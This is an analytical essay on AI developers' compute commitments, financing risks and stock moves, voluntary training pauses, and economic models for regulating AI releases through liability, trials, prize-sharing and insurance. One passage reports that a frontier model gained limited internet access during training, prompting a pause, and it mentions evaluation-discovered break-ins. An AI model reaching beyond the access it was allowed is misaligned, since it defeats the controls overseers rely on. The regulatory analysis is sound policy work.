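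Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is conditional or can be terminated by the parties. The split was similar in an earlier draft of the filing, in which about 80% of a $518 billion plan was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September.

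Anthropic's bills start fairly small and then grow. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, roughly its current annual revenue. About half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That implies an average of about $117 billion a year over the next three and a quarter years. Anthropic needs to grow a lot just to pay for computing power, although so far it has grown much faster than these bills require.

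Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from usage-based sales, and those customers can generally cut back whenever they like. If they did, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

A fall in sales wouldn't necessarily slow the development of more capable AI, either. At most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was for serving customers, and most of the rest was for training, research and internal use. A company that has to pay for chips its customers aren't using can train another model on them at little extra cost. As long as Anthropic could keep up its payments, weak demand might even leave more capacity for research.

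### Who pays if Anthropic can't

In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that senior lenders, who are repaid first, are providing about 69% of the money. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom covers the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

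Suppose 100 is outstanding, with the loans still in their original proportions, and the chips sell for 30. Broadcom pays 42.5, so the lenders get 72.5. The senior lenders recover all of their 69 and the junior lenders 3.5 of their 31. Broadcom, the chip supplier, could end up owing about $43 billion in total and losing more than the banks. Moody's, a credit rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would add to its risk.

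The chips might be hard to sell. Broadcom makes them to Google's design, and an analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that they are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Any slump bad enough to stop Anthropic from paying would probably also leave other developers with chips to sell.

Anthropic can put off some of the cost by paying up to $42 billion of its lease bills to Broadcom in notes that can convert into shares. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate is 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price. At that discount, $1 billion of notes becomes shares worth about $1.18 billion, which reduces the value of the other shareholders' stakes.

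### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI is private and publishes less, and the reported totals mix plans with contracts.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | About $600 billion | OpenAI's target for computing spending |
| July | $750 billion | A higher projection, to 2030 |
| July | $856 billion | A presentation to investors |
| November | $614 billion | Bernstein's estimate for disclosed contracts, to 2030 |
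| December | Over $730 billion | Contracts with five suppliers, some of them maximums |

The $750 billion figure is from Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and the $856 billion figure is from Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Of the later estimates for 2030, the investment firm Bernstein's is the lowest, even though it assumes that every contract goes ahead on schedule. IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻* reports that construction delays, canceled projects and changes to hardware orders could reduce that spending. OpenAI starts paying for each site when it opens, so if a supplier finishes late, OpenAI's payments also start later. Bernstein expects those payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

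Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of it this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but the largest computing bills come later.

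Some of OpenAI's best-known deals were never firm. The German article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) finds that, of OpenAI's agreements with chip companies, only AMD's is binding. Nvidia's is a letter of intent, and Broadcom's terms are unpublished. Nvidia originally planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In February it invested $30 billion, as OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirms. Announcements like these can make the industry look more committed than it is.

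Oracle has much less room to change course. Its contract to supply OpenAI is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027, and it has to build the data centers first. Its debt, including leases, is about $167 billion, and its credit rating is one step above junk. The company says it has secured all the money for the project after raising another $20 billion, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. That funding lets Oracle build the data centers but doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will be able to pay for them.

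### Bonds, leases and specialist cloud companies

The largest cloud companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. In July, Moody's estimated the direct debt of Oracle, the specialist CoreWeave and the four largest spenders at about $460 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

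Some obligations don't appear in those numbers. Meta is financing data centers in Louisiana and Texas through separate companies in which it owns 20%. The sites will cost $41 billion, and outside investors will cover most of that. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

Specialist cloud companies (neoclouds) mostly rent out AI chips that they bought with borrowed money, and unlike Amazon or Microsoft they have little other income. Suppose one takes in 100 a year in rent, spends 20 on power and staff, and owes its lenders 70. If rents fall by 15%, it has 65 left, which is too little to pay its lenders. Bernstein thinks these companies will be in danger when computing power stops being scarce.

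Nvidia has taken on part of this risk. It agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, and it guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a campus that will house its chips for OpenAI. Such guarantees protect lenders, but if demand fell, Nvidia would lose sales and also owe payments under them.

### Memory

AI companies have also reserved much of the world's supply of memory chips. The research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 as a result. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported in the spring that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027.

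Commitments to make and buy memory for AI are probably among the easier ones to reverse, because phone and computer makers are short of memory and would buy more if AI orders fell. Manufacturers would still lose today's very high prices, and they would have to recover the cost of any new factories built for AI orders while selling at lower prices. Buyers with fixed orders would also lose money if prices dropped before delivery.

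### The fall in AI shares

In the month to October 23, an index of semiconductor shares fell 14% and CoreWeave fell more than 38%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost over 12% in the first trading session after its quarterly results. The slump continued into November. An analyst in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* attributes it to fears that AI was earning less than investors had hoped and that companies would cut their spending.

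Investors had begun to buy again when news broke on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The table compares how much the companies that supply OpenAI's computing power depend on it with how far their shares fell that day.

| Supplier | OpenAI contract | Largest possible share of the supplier's orders | Share price, December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 45% | −9.4% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% | −3.7% |
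| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% (cloud business only) | −1.7% |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | 17% | −12.2% |
| Cerebras | $20 billion | – | −17.7% |

Of the four companies whose share of business from OpenAI is known, CoreWeave depends on OpenAI the least, but its stock fell the most. CoreWeave is heavily in debt, so investors seem to have worried about which suppliers could survive a loss as well as which would suffer one. Cerebras, a small chip company, has an OpenAI contract worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue. These price moves cover only one day, and Nvidia's fall of about 8% also followed a difficult Senate hearing for its chief executive.

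UBS expects some projects to be late and some specialists to merge, but it doesn't expect spending to collapse, since specialists account for so little of it. The Business Times thinks a painful correction is likely. It argues that companies took on debt expecting spending to keep accelerating, so trouble could start even if spending only levels off. UBS's own forecasts come close to a leveling off, with spending growing by 40% in 2027 but only 7% in 2028, from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. UBS also lists slower revenue growth at AI developers as a warning sign, and OpenAI's revenue has already stalled.

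Some projects are late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as local opposition. Data Center Watch counted about $200 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. If a company has already bought the chips, this kind of delay brings little of the usual benefit of waiting, because the chips age in storage.

### Promises to pause

Developers have also made commitments about how they will develop AI, and these have been easier to rewrite than the computing contracts. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The third version, in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI had similarly revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival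 released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

In Tan's race model, a developer that stops alone may only let a rival win, which is why it would want such a clause. But if every developer's promise depends on the others, a single developer that carries on releases all the rest from theirs. Each developer also has to judge whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable, and one that wants to continue can easily conclude that they aren't.

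Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its share prospectus, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. When employees of leading developers asked in an open letter for the ability to slow AI development, OpenAI replied that the world would need to do so "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

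### The pauses of 2026

Each company then stopped some of its work without waiting for the other. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

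OpenAI stopped in September because of an incident and started again once it had changed its procedures. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Waiting is worth more when, as here, a company can decide what to do next based on what it has learned.

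Anthropic promised less in February than it had in 2023, but in November it did more than Mowshowitz had expected in October from its prospectus. Developers' written statements about pausing have not been a reliable guide to what they do, in either direction.

The delay may not give the world much more time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which may be part of the reason, and its rivals are also still working. If Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on day 100 and a rival on day 103, delaying Anthropic by 42 days postpones the first arrival by only three. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants superintelligence delayed until 2040, so the group isn't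 opposed to delays, though it may want to show that short voluntary ones are too weak. Even a delay that barely changes the timeline could improve safety if Anthropic uses it to fix a problem.

The delay shows that a leading developer can pause for a few weeks without investors obviously punishing it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news affected the price that week too. The risk of losing the race over six weeks is probably well below the 32% at which the optimist in the first example should stop waiting.

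None of the pauses eased the terms of a computing contract. At the coming year's rate, Anthropic owes about $8 billion for six weeks of computing power whether or not it trains a new model. It can afford that because it could use the chips to serve customers, who it says want more capacity than it has. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to pay for. Anthropic would have to keep customers with aging models while rivals released better ones, just as its annual bill rose well above what it earns today. It could end the SpaceXAI contract within months, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments into the 2030s.

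## What corrects a developer who doubts the harm

The developers that paused in 2026 took the danger seriously, but a developer that thinks its system is almost harmless has no reason to pause. If it is wrong, somebody else has to stop it or make it pay for the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a regulator could do that without knowing what the developer really believes.

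### Paying for harm afterwards or in advance

Suppose a release is worth 60 to a developer and will do either 200 of harm to other people or none. Society puts the chance of harm at 50%, so it expects 100 of harm. The developer puts the chance at 10% and expects 20. By society's estimate, the expected harm exceeds the release's value by 40.

| Rule | What the developer expects to pay | Expected gain for the developer | Does it release? |
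|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| Pay for actual harm afterwards | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Pay 100 in advance | 100 | −40 | No |

A *Pigouvian tax* is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging for actual harm works if the developer and society share the same beliefs, because the developer then also expects to pay 100. It fails here because the developer doesn't expect to have to pay. A charge paid in advance is the same amount whatever the developer believes about the danger.

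Liability can also fail when the developer and society agree about the risk. If a developer accepts society's 50% estimate of the chance of harm but can pay at most the 60 it earns, it expects to pay only 30, so it releases the system. Victims may also be unable to prove which system harmed them.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favorable to liability. In its model, a tax on expected harm gives the best result, but regulators may find it hard to tax a harm that nobody has confirmed. If they can tax only confirmed harms, liability does at least as well as the tax, because companies take into account harms they suspect. But everyone in the model starts with the same estimate of the danger. A developer that doubts the harm won't take it into account, so liability loses much of this advantage.

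Guerreiro and colleagues see a similar choice in current law. The United States relies mostly on liability after harm occurs, while the European Union bans some uses and provides for testing before release. They think the American approach works best when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two groups don't disagree much.

### Why advance charges can still fail

In the example above, the regulator needs to know only society's estimate. In Guerreiro and colleagues' full model, the right charge also depends on what the developer believes.

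The right charge is harder to set when a system may also harm its developer. Suppose a different release is worth 105. Society expects it to do 100 of harm to other people and 10 to the developer, which is more than the release is worth. The developer expects only 2 of harm to itself, so after paying 100 in advance it still expects to gain 3. The right charge is 108, which includes the 8 of harm to itself that the developer overlooks. A developer that agreed with society would owe only 100. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, an optimist can therefore save money by pretending to be worried.

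The regulator could avoid asking by taxing away all the revenue from any release it considers harmful. That is enough to stop a full release, but it doesn't help the regulator decide how large a trial to allow.

For example, suppose a trial with n users has a √(n/10,000) chance of showing whether a system is harmful, and each user reduces social welfare by 1 on average. Society values the answer at 4,000 because it could then release the system to everyone if the system is safe. The best trial has 400 users. It has a 20% chance of giving an answer, and its net value is 0.2 × 4,000 − 400 = 400.

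An optimistic developer thinks the system is probably safe, and so values finding out at 8,000. Even if it pays the full cost of 1 per user, it wants a trial with 1,600 users. By society's estimate, that trial has a net value of 0.4 × 4,000 − 1,600 = 0.

Charging this developer an extra 1 per user would reduce its trial to 400 users. But the same charge would lead a developer that shares society's beliefs to test on only 100. If the regulator can't tell the two developers apart, no single rate per user works for both. A limit of 400 users works for both, because without the extra charge neither would choose a trial smaller than that.

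Not every tax would fail. A tax could achieve the same result by taking all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge, but such a tax would effectively be a limit on users.

### A limited trial, then approval or withdrawal

They propose that the regulator act in two stages:

1. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of users for a trial.
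2. After seeing the results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

In the opening example, a trial with 5% of users would lose society 2 on average, which is 5% of 40. If the trial showed for certain whether the system was harmful, society would have a 50% chance of a later release worth 60, or 30 on average. The plan would then be worth 30 − 2 = 28, compared with −40 for an immediate release and 0 for a ban. The regulator doesn't need to know that the developer would rather release at once.

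Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that many people used to find it implausible that an AI company would restrict a release to learn about its dangers. They point out that Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos before any wider release. This shows that such trials are practical, but it is weaker evidence about developers who doubt the harm, since Anthropic chose the restriction itself. In the paper's model, a developer runs a trial voluntarily only if it expects to suffer enough from the harm.

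A trial's value depends on how much it reveals, and a dangerous system may pass, as the earlier safety-test example showed. Suppose harmful systems pass this trial half the time. After a pass, society should still put the chance of harm at one-third. The expected harm is then 67, which is more than the release is worth, so the trial would have cost 2 without changing whether society should want the release.

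The remedy also uses society's beliefs as the standard, which people who disagree about AI may not accept. If the developer's 10% is correct, an immediate release would gain 40 on average, and the trial delays most of that gain. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that no developer is more worried than the regulator. A regulator less worried than the developers would approve everything they wanted to release.

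Finally, the regulator must be able to undo a release. If it can't, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator should forbid any release that it expects to do more harm than good. A company can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an AI model that people have downloaded.

### Whether to ship and learn

In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that the risks of AI are real but that the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn". Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out when this would be right. In Gans's model, people discover a technology's harm only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

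Suppose the technology brings benefits b in each of two periods and does harm d in each if it turns out to be harmful. If people can stop using it, everyone should adopt it at once when the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. Gans's proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but the proof implies a plus. The table uses b = 60, d = 200 and δ = 1.

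| What people can do | Chance of harm below which everyone should adopt at once |
|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 30% |
| Learn from use, and stop | 46% |
| Learn from use, but not stop | 18% |

Learning from use therefore justifies a larger risk only if people can act on what they learn. When they can't stop, it is often better to start with fewer users or none.

In Gans's model, if society puts the chance of harm at 50%, the best choice is no release at all, even as a small trial. A trial with 5% of users would have only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful system. If it exposed no harm, the chance of harm would still be about 49%, too high for a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues favor a small trial in such cases because they assume that the first few users reveal much more than their share of the information about harm.

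Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not they use the technology. The only downside of waiting is then the benefits they miss in the meantime, and it is best to adopt gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

They also find that a faster-growing technology can be a reason to wait longer. Suppose a new technology produces 1.5 a year and an old one produces 1. Each year there is a 2% chance that the new technology turns out to be disastrous. If it does, there is a 50% chance that its users can't switch back. The damage would be 3 a year and grow with the technology. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 10%.

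| Growth of the new technology | Loss from being stuck with it | Expected loss per year | Gain per year | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5 + 25 = 37.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Adopt |
| 8% | 12.5 + 75 = 87.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | Wait |

The 12.5 is the value of the output lost from the old technology, and the other figure is the damage minus the new technology's output. Faster growth raises the possible loss but doesn't change what users gain this year.

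Companies that don't pay for all the damage from AI will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a different tax for each sector, since AI may be much more dangerous in some uses than in others. If such taxes aren't possible, they would keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

Whether a developer should release a system and learn from its use probably depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. For those, the case for release is fairly strong. It is much weaker for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one misuse might be irreversible and experts can look for the ability before release. The break-ins of summer 2026 were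 also discovered through evaluations rather than ordinary use, though the evaluations themselves harmed outsiders.

### Sharing the prize

A regulator that deals with one developer at a time can still leave two rivals racing each other. Tan proposes giving the loser a large enough share of the prize that neither has a reason to rush.

In Tan's race model (prize V, deployment cost I, chance of a safe system p, catastrophe cost D, follower's share S), the two developers together gain from deployment only if

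V > (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p

A developer that is sure its rival will deploy races when V is above I/((1 − 2S)p). To stop them from racing too early, Tan sets the two thresholds equal. The p in each denominator cancels, leaving

I/(1 − 2S) = I + 2(1 − p)D

and therefore

S = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

This matches the formula in Tan's paper. With I = 10, p = 0.8 and D = 50, the share is 10/30, or one-third. The race threshold rises from 12.5 to 10/(1/3 × 0.8) = 37.5. The leader's break-even threshold becomes (10 + 10)/(2/3 × 0.8), which is also 37.5, so the suicide region disappears. The thresholds always meet at this share. When the prize is worth 37.5, the developers' combined expected gain is zero and leading is worth the same as following, so each developer expects to gain nothing.

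The required share rises with the cost of a catastrophe, and is about 48% if D is 500. Developers could promise to share the prize through a *windfall clause*, an advance agreement to give away part of any exceptional profits from AI. But if AGI gave the winner as much power as Tan expects, it is hard to see who could make the winner keep that promise.

### Money set aside before release

Tan's other remedy is private liability, an extra penalty for the developer that deploys an unsafe system. If the winner takes the whole prize, a penalty of 2D, or 100 in the example, also raises the race threshold to 37.5. The leader then weighs a loss equal to what the two developers would suffer together.

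Nobody could collect this penalty after an existential disaster, so Tan wants developers to hand over the money before they deploy, to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit even if no disaster followed.

Tan's formula, however, counts the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which makes a large difference if the developer doubts the danger. The table compares a developer that accepts p = 0.8 with one that puts the chance of a safe system at 0.95. The aim is to keep both from racing for a prize below 37.5.

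| Remedy | Race threshold at p = 0.8 | Race threshold at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Penalty of 100 if the system is unsafe | 37.5 | 15.8 |
| Certain charge of 20 | 37.5 | 31.6 |
| One-third of the prize for the follower | 37.5 | 31.6 |

The penalty has little effect on the doubting developer, which expects to pay only 5. The certain charge works much better, for the same reason that advance payment did in the first example. Prize-sharing works just as well because it reduces the reward for winning, which the doubter believes in, and doesn't depend on a disaster the doubter thinks is unlikely.

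Tan argues that developers can't reliably estimate the chance of an existential disaster and so can't safely ignore it when they deploy. This seems too hopeful about a developer confident in its own low estimate. The certificate is a better answer because an outside evaluator then decides whether the developer loses its money.

Tan admits that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some dangerous releases. Tan expects deposits to work best for disasters that people survive.

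### What an insurer believes

Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the danger with an insurer's. In the opening example, an insurer that sees a 40% chance of 200 in harm has to charge at least 80, which is more than the release is worth. If the insurer sees a 25% chance, it can charge 50, and the developer goes ahead with a profit of 10. Without a legal requirement, a developer that expects only 20 in harm would not buy either policy.

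If many insurers compete, the developer can choose the one that is least worried. The lowest estimate of the risk then sets the price, much as the most optimistic developer decides in the unilateralist's curse. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have also charged too little in the past to win customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that a single specialized insurer cover the leading developers for catastrophes, ideally one owned by its customers (a mutual). The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer's optimism would again affect the price.

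Each member of a mutual, an insurer owned by the industry, would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a good reason to check the others' safety. But if the whole industry underestimates the danger, the mutual may too.

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. An insurer can limit this by making the developer pay part of each loss, inspecting its work, or refusing coverage. Trout thinks this supervision can be especially useful for rare disasters that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors put little pressure on companies to prevent them. However, insurance policies usually exclude such disasters.

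Guerreiro and colleagues note that some major insurers have also tried to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary corporate policies. If the law required insurance, a refusal would work like a ban, but otherwise the developer can go without. An insurer may refuse because it thinks AI is very dangerous, but it may also be unable to estimate the risk, or fear that one faulty model would lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

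Extinction would lead to no claims, so an insurer that puts its probability at 10% has no more reason to include it in the premium than one that puts it at zero.
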